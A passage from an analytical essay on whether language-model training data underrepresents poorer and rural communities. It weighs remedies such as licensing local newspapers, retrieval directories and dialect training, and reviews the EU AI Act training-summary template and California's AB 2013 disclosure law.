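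Licensing local newspapers would bring in far more text for the effort. If each of the roughly 2,800 rural outlets in Metzger's count has published 10,000 words a week for 20 years, together they have about 29 billion words, or around 39 billion tokens. That is 0.7% of Olmo's corpus, though developers may already have some of it from crawls. Developers could avoid hundreds of separate contracts by going through state press associations, and the fees might help some papers survive. But most of the writers would still be graduates, and a family that wrote an obituary probably wouldn't know that the paper had sold it.

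### Fixes that leave the corpus alone

No published experiment appears to have added text by poorer or rural people to a corpus and then measured whether models worked better for them. The closest evidence is indirect. Deleting documents makes models less accurate about the facts in them, and adding German text makes models better at German. These results make it likely that adding text by poorer or rural people would help, but they don't show how much it would help compared with other fixes.

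For local facts, giving a model a source to consult looks better than changing its training text. In Chen and colleagues' study, a list of real venues prevented most of the invented restaurants, and a county could do the same for clinics and food banks by keeping a directory that chatbots can read. The directory could also include changes made after the model was trained, such as a clinic closing. Ordinary web search is a weaker substitute.

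Retrieval is less useful for dialect, since the model has to understand the question before it can look anything up. More text in the dialect is a natural remedy, and a developer could add it by continuing to train a finished model, which costs much less than starting again. When a model makes unequal decisions, a plain instruction may help more than new text, as it did for Gemini's gap between rich and poor ZIP codes.

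Ziems and colleagues argue that developers should consider human concerns at every step, including the choice of data, rather than leave them to "a cursory post-training stage". That is sensible where the fix takes little work, such as checking which communities' text a filter removes before using it. Their argument is a much weaker reason to rebuild a corpus until every group has its share. The fifth premise therefore has some support for text in dialects, but little for local facts or for decisions about people.

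### What disclosure rules reveal

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer has tried any of this. The European Union's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of that summary. One of its stated aims is to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of the model's training data.

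| Subject | What the provider has to publish |
|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three ranges, the middle one being 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens |
| Regional or demographic features of all the data | A description, if the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give |
| Pages the provider crawled itself | A description, including geographic and demographic characteristics, and the names of the largest 10% of domains |
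| Large public datasets, such as Common Crawl snapshots | Name, link and general approach to selecting any part used |
| Commercially licensed data | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images or something else |
| Exact mix of sources | Nothing |

The list of domains is the most useful part. Most websites are tiny, so a county weekly with thousands of articles might well be in the largest 10%, and researchers could check which weeklies appear. The list wouldn't show how much text each one supplied, and it probably wouldn't include a farmer's blog with thirty posts. The Commission also recommends that providers tell rights holders on request whether they used a particular site, so a small paper could ask.

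A developer who took the same pages from Common Crawl would not have to list any domains, because the template treats Common Crawl as a public dataset. Even from a complete list, readers could learn little about who wrote the text. Al Ghussin and colleagues could link only a quarter of documents to a country by their web addresses, and a writer's country is a poor guide to their income.

Compliance started slowly. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft, but nothing from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They gave Apertus, a Swiss model, an A for transparency and Microsoft's document a D. Providers can describe regional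 content in an optional comments box, as the makers of Bielik, a Polish model, did when they mentioned that their data included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two regional languages of Poland.

The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) four days earlier and followed it in September with one for GPT-6 Astra. The office sent providers its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Researchers and journalists are still critical. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website that grades the summaries, links to an August news report about "half-hearted data disclosures".

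California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" of training datasets that covers twelve topics, according to a court description quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics include the data's sources, collection dates, and whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material (Tech Newsday, *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, 2026). A developer could cover all of these topics without giving any figures by region or income.

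Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that training datasets are trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case, but Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the ruling didn't decide whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and in July CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page from an AI policy group, said a decision was expected later in the year.

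Neither law, then, requires disclosures that would reveal a skew by income or rurality. A provider could fully comply with the EU template while its filter removed twice as much rural text as urban text, because the template requires only a general account of how the provider selected from large public datasets. Publishing token totals by county, before and after filtering, would reveal the rural skew but not a skew by writers' incomes.
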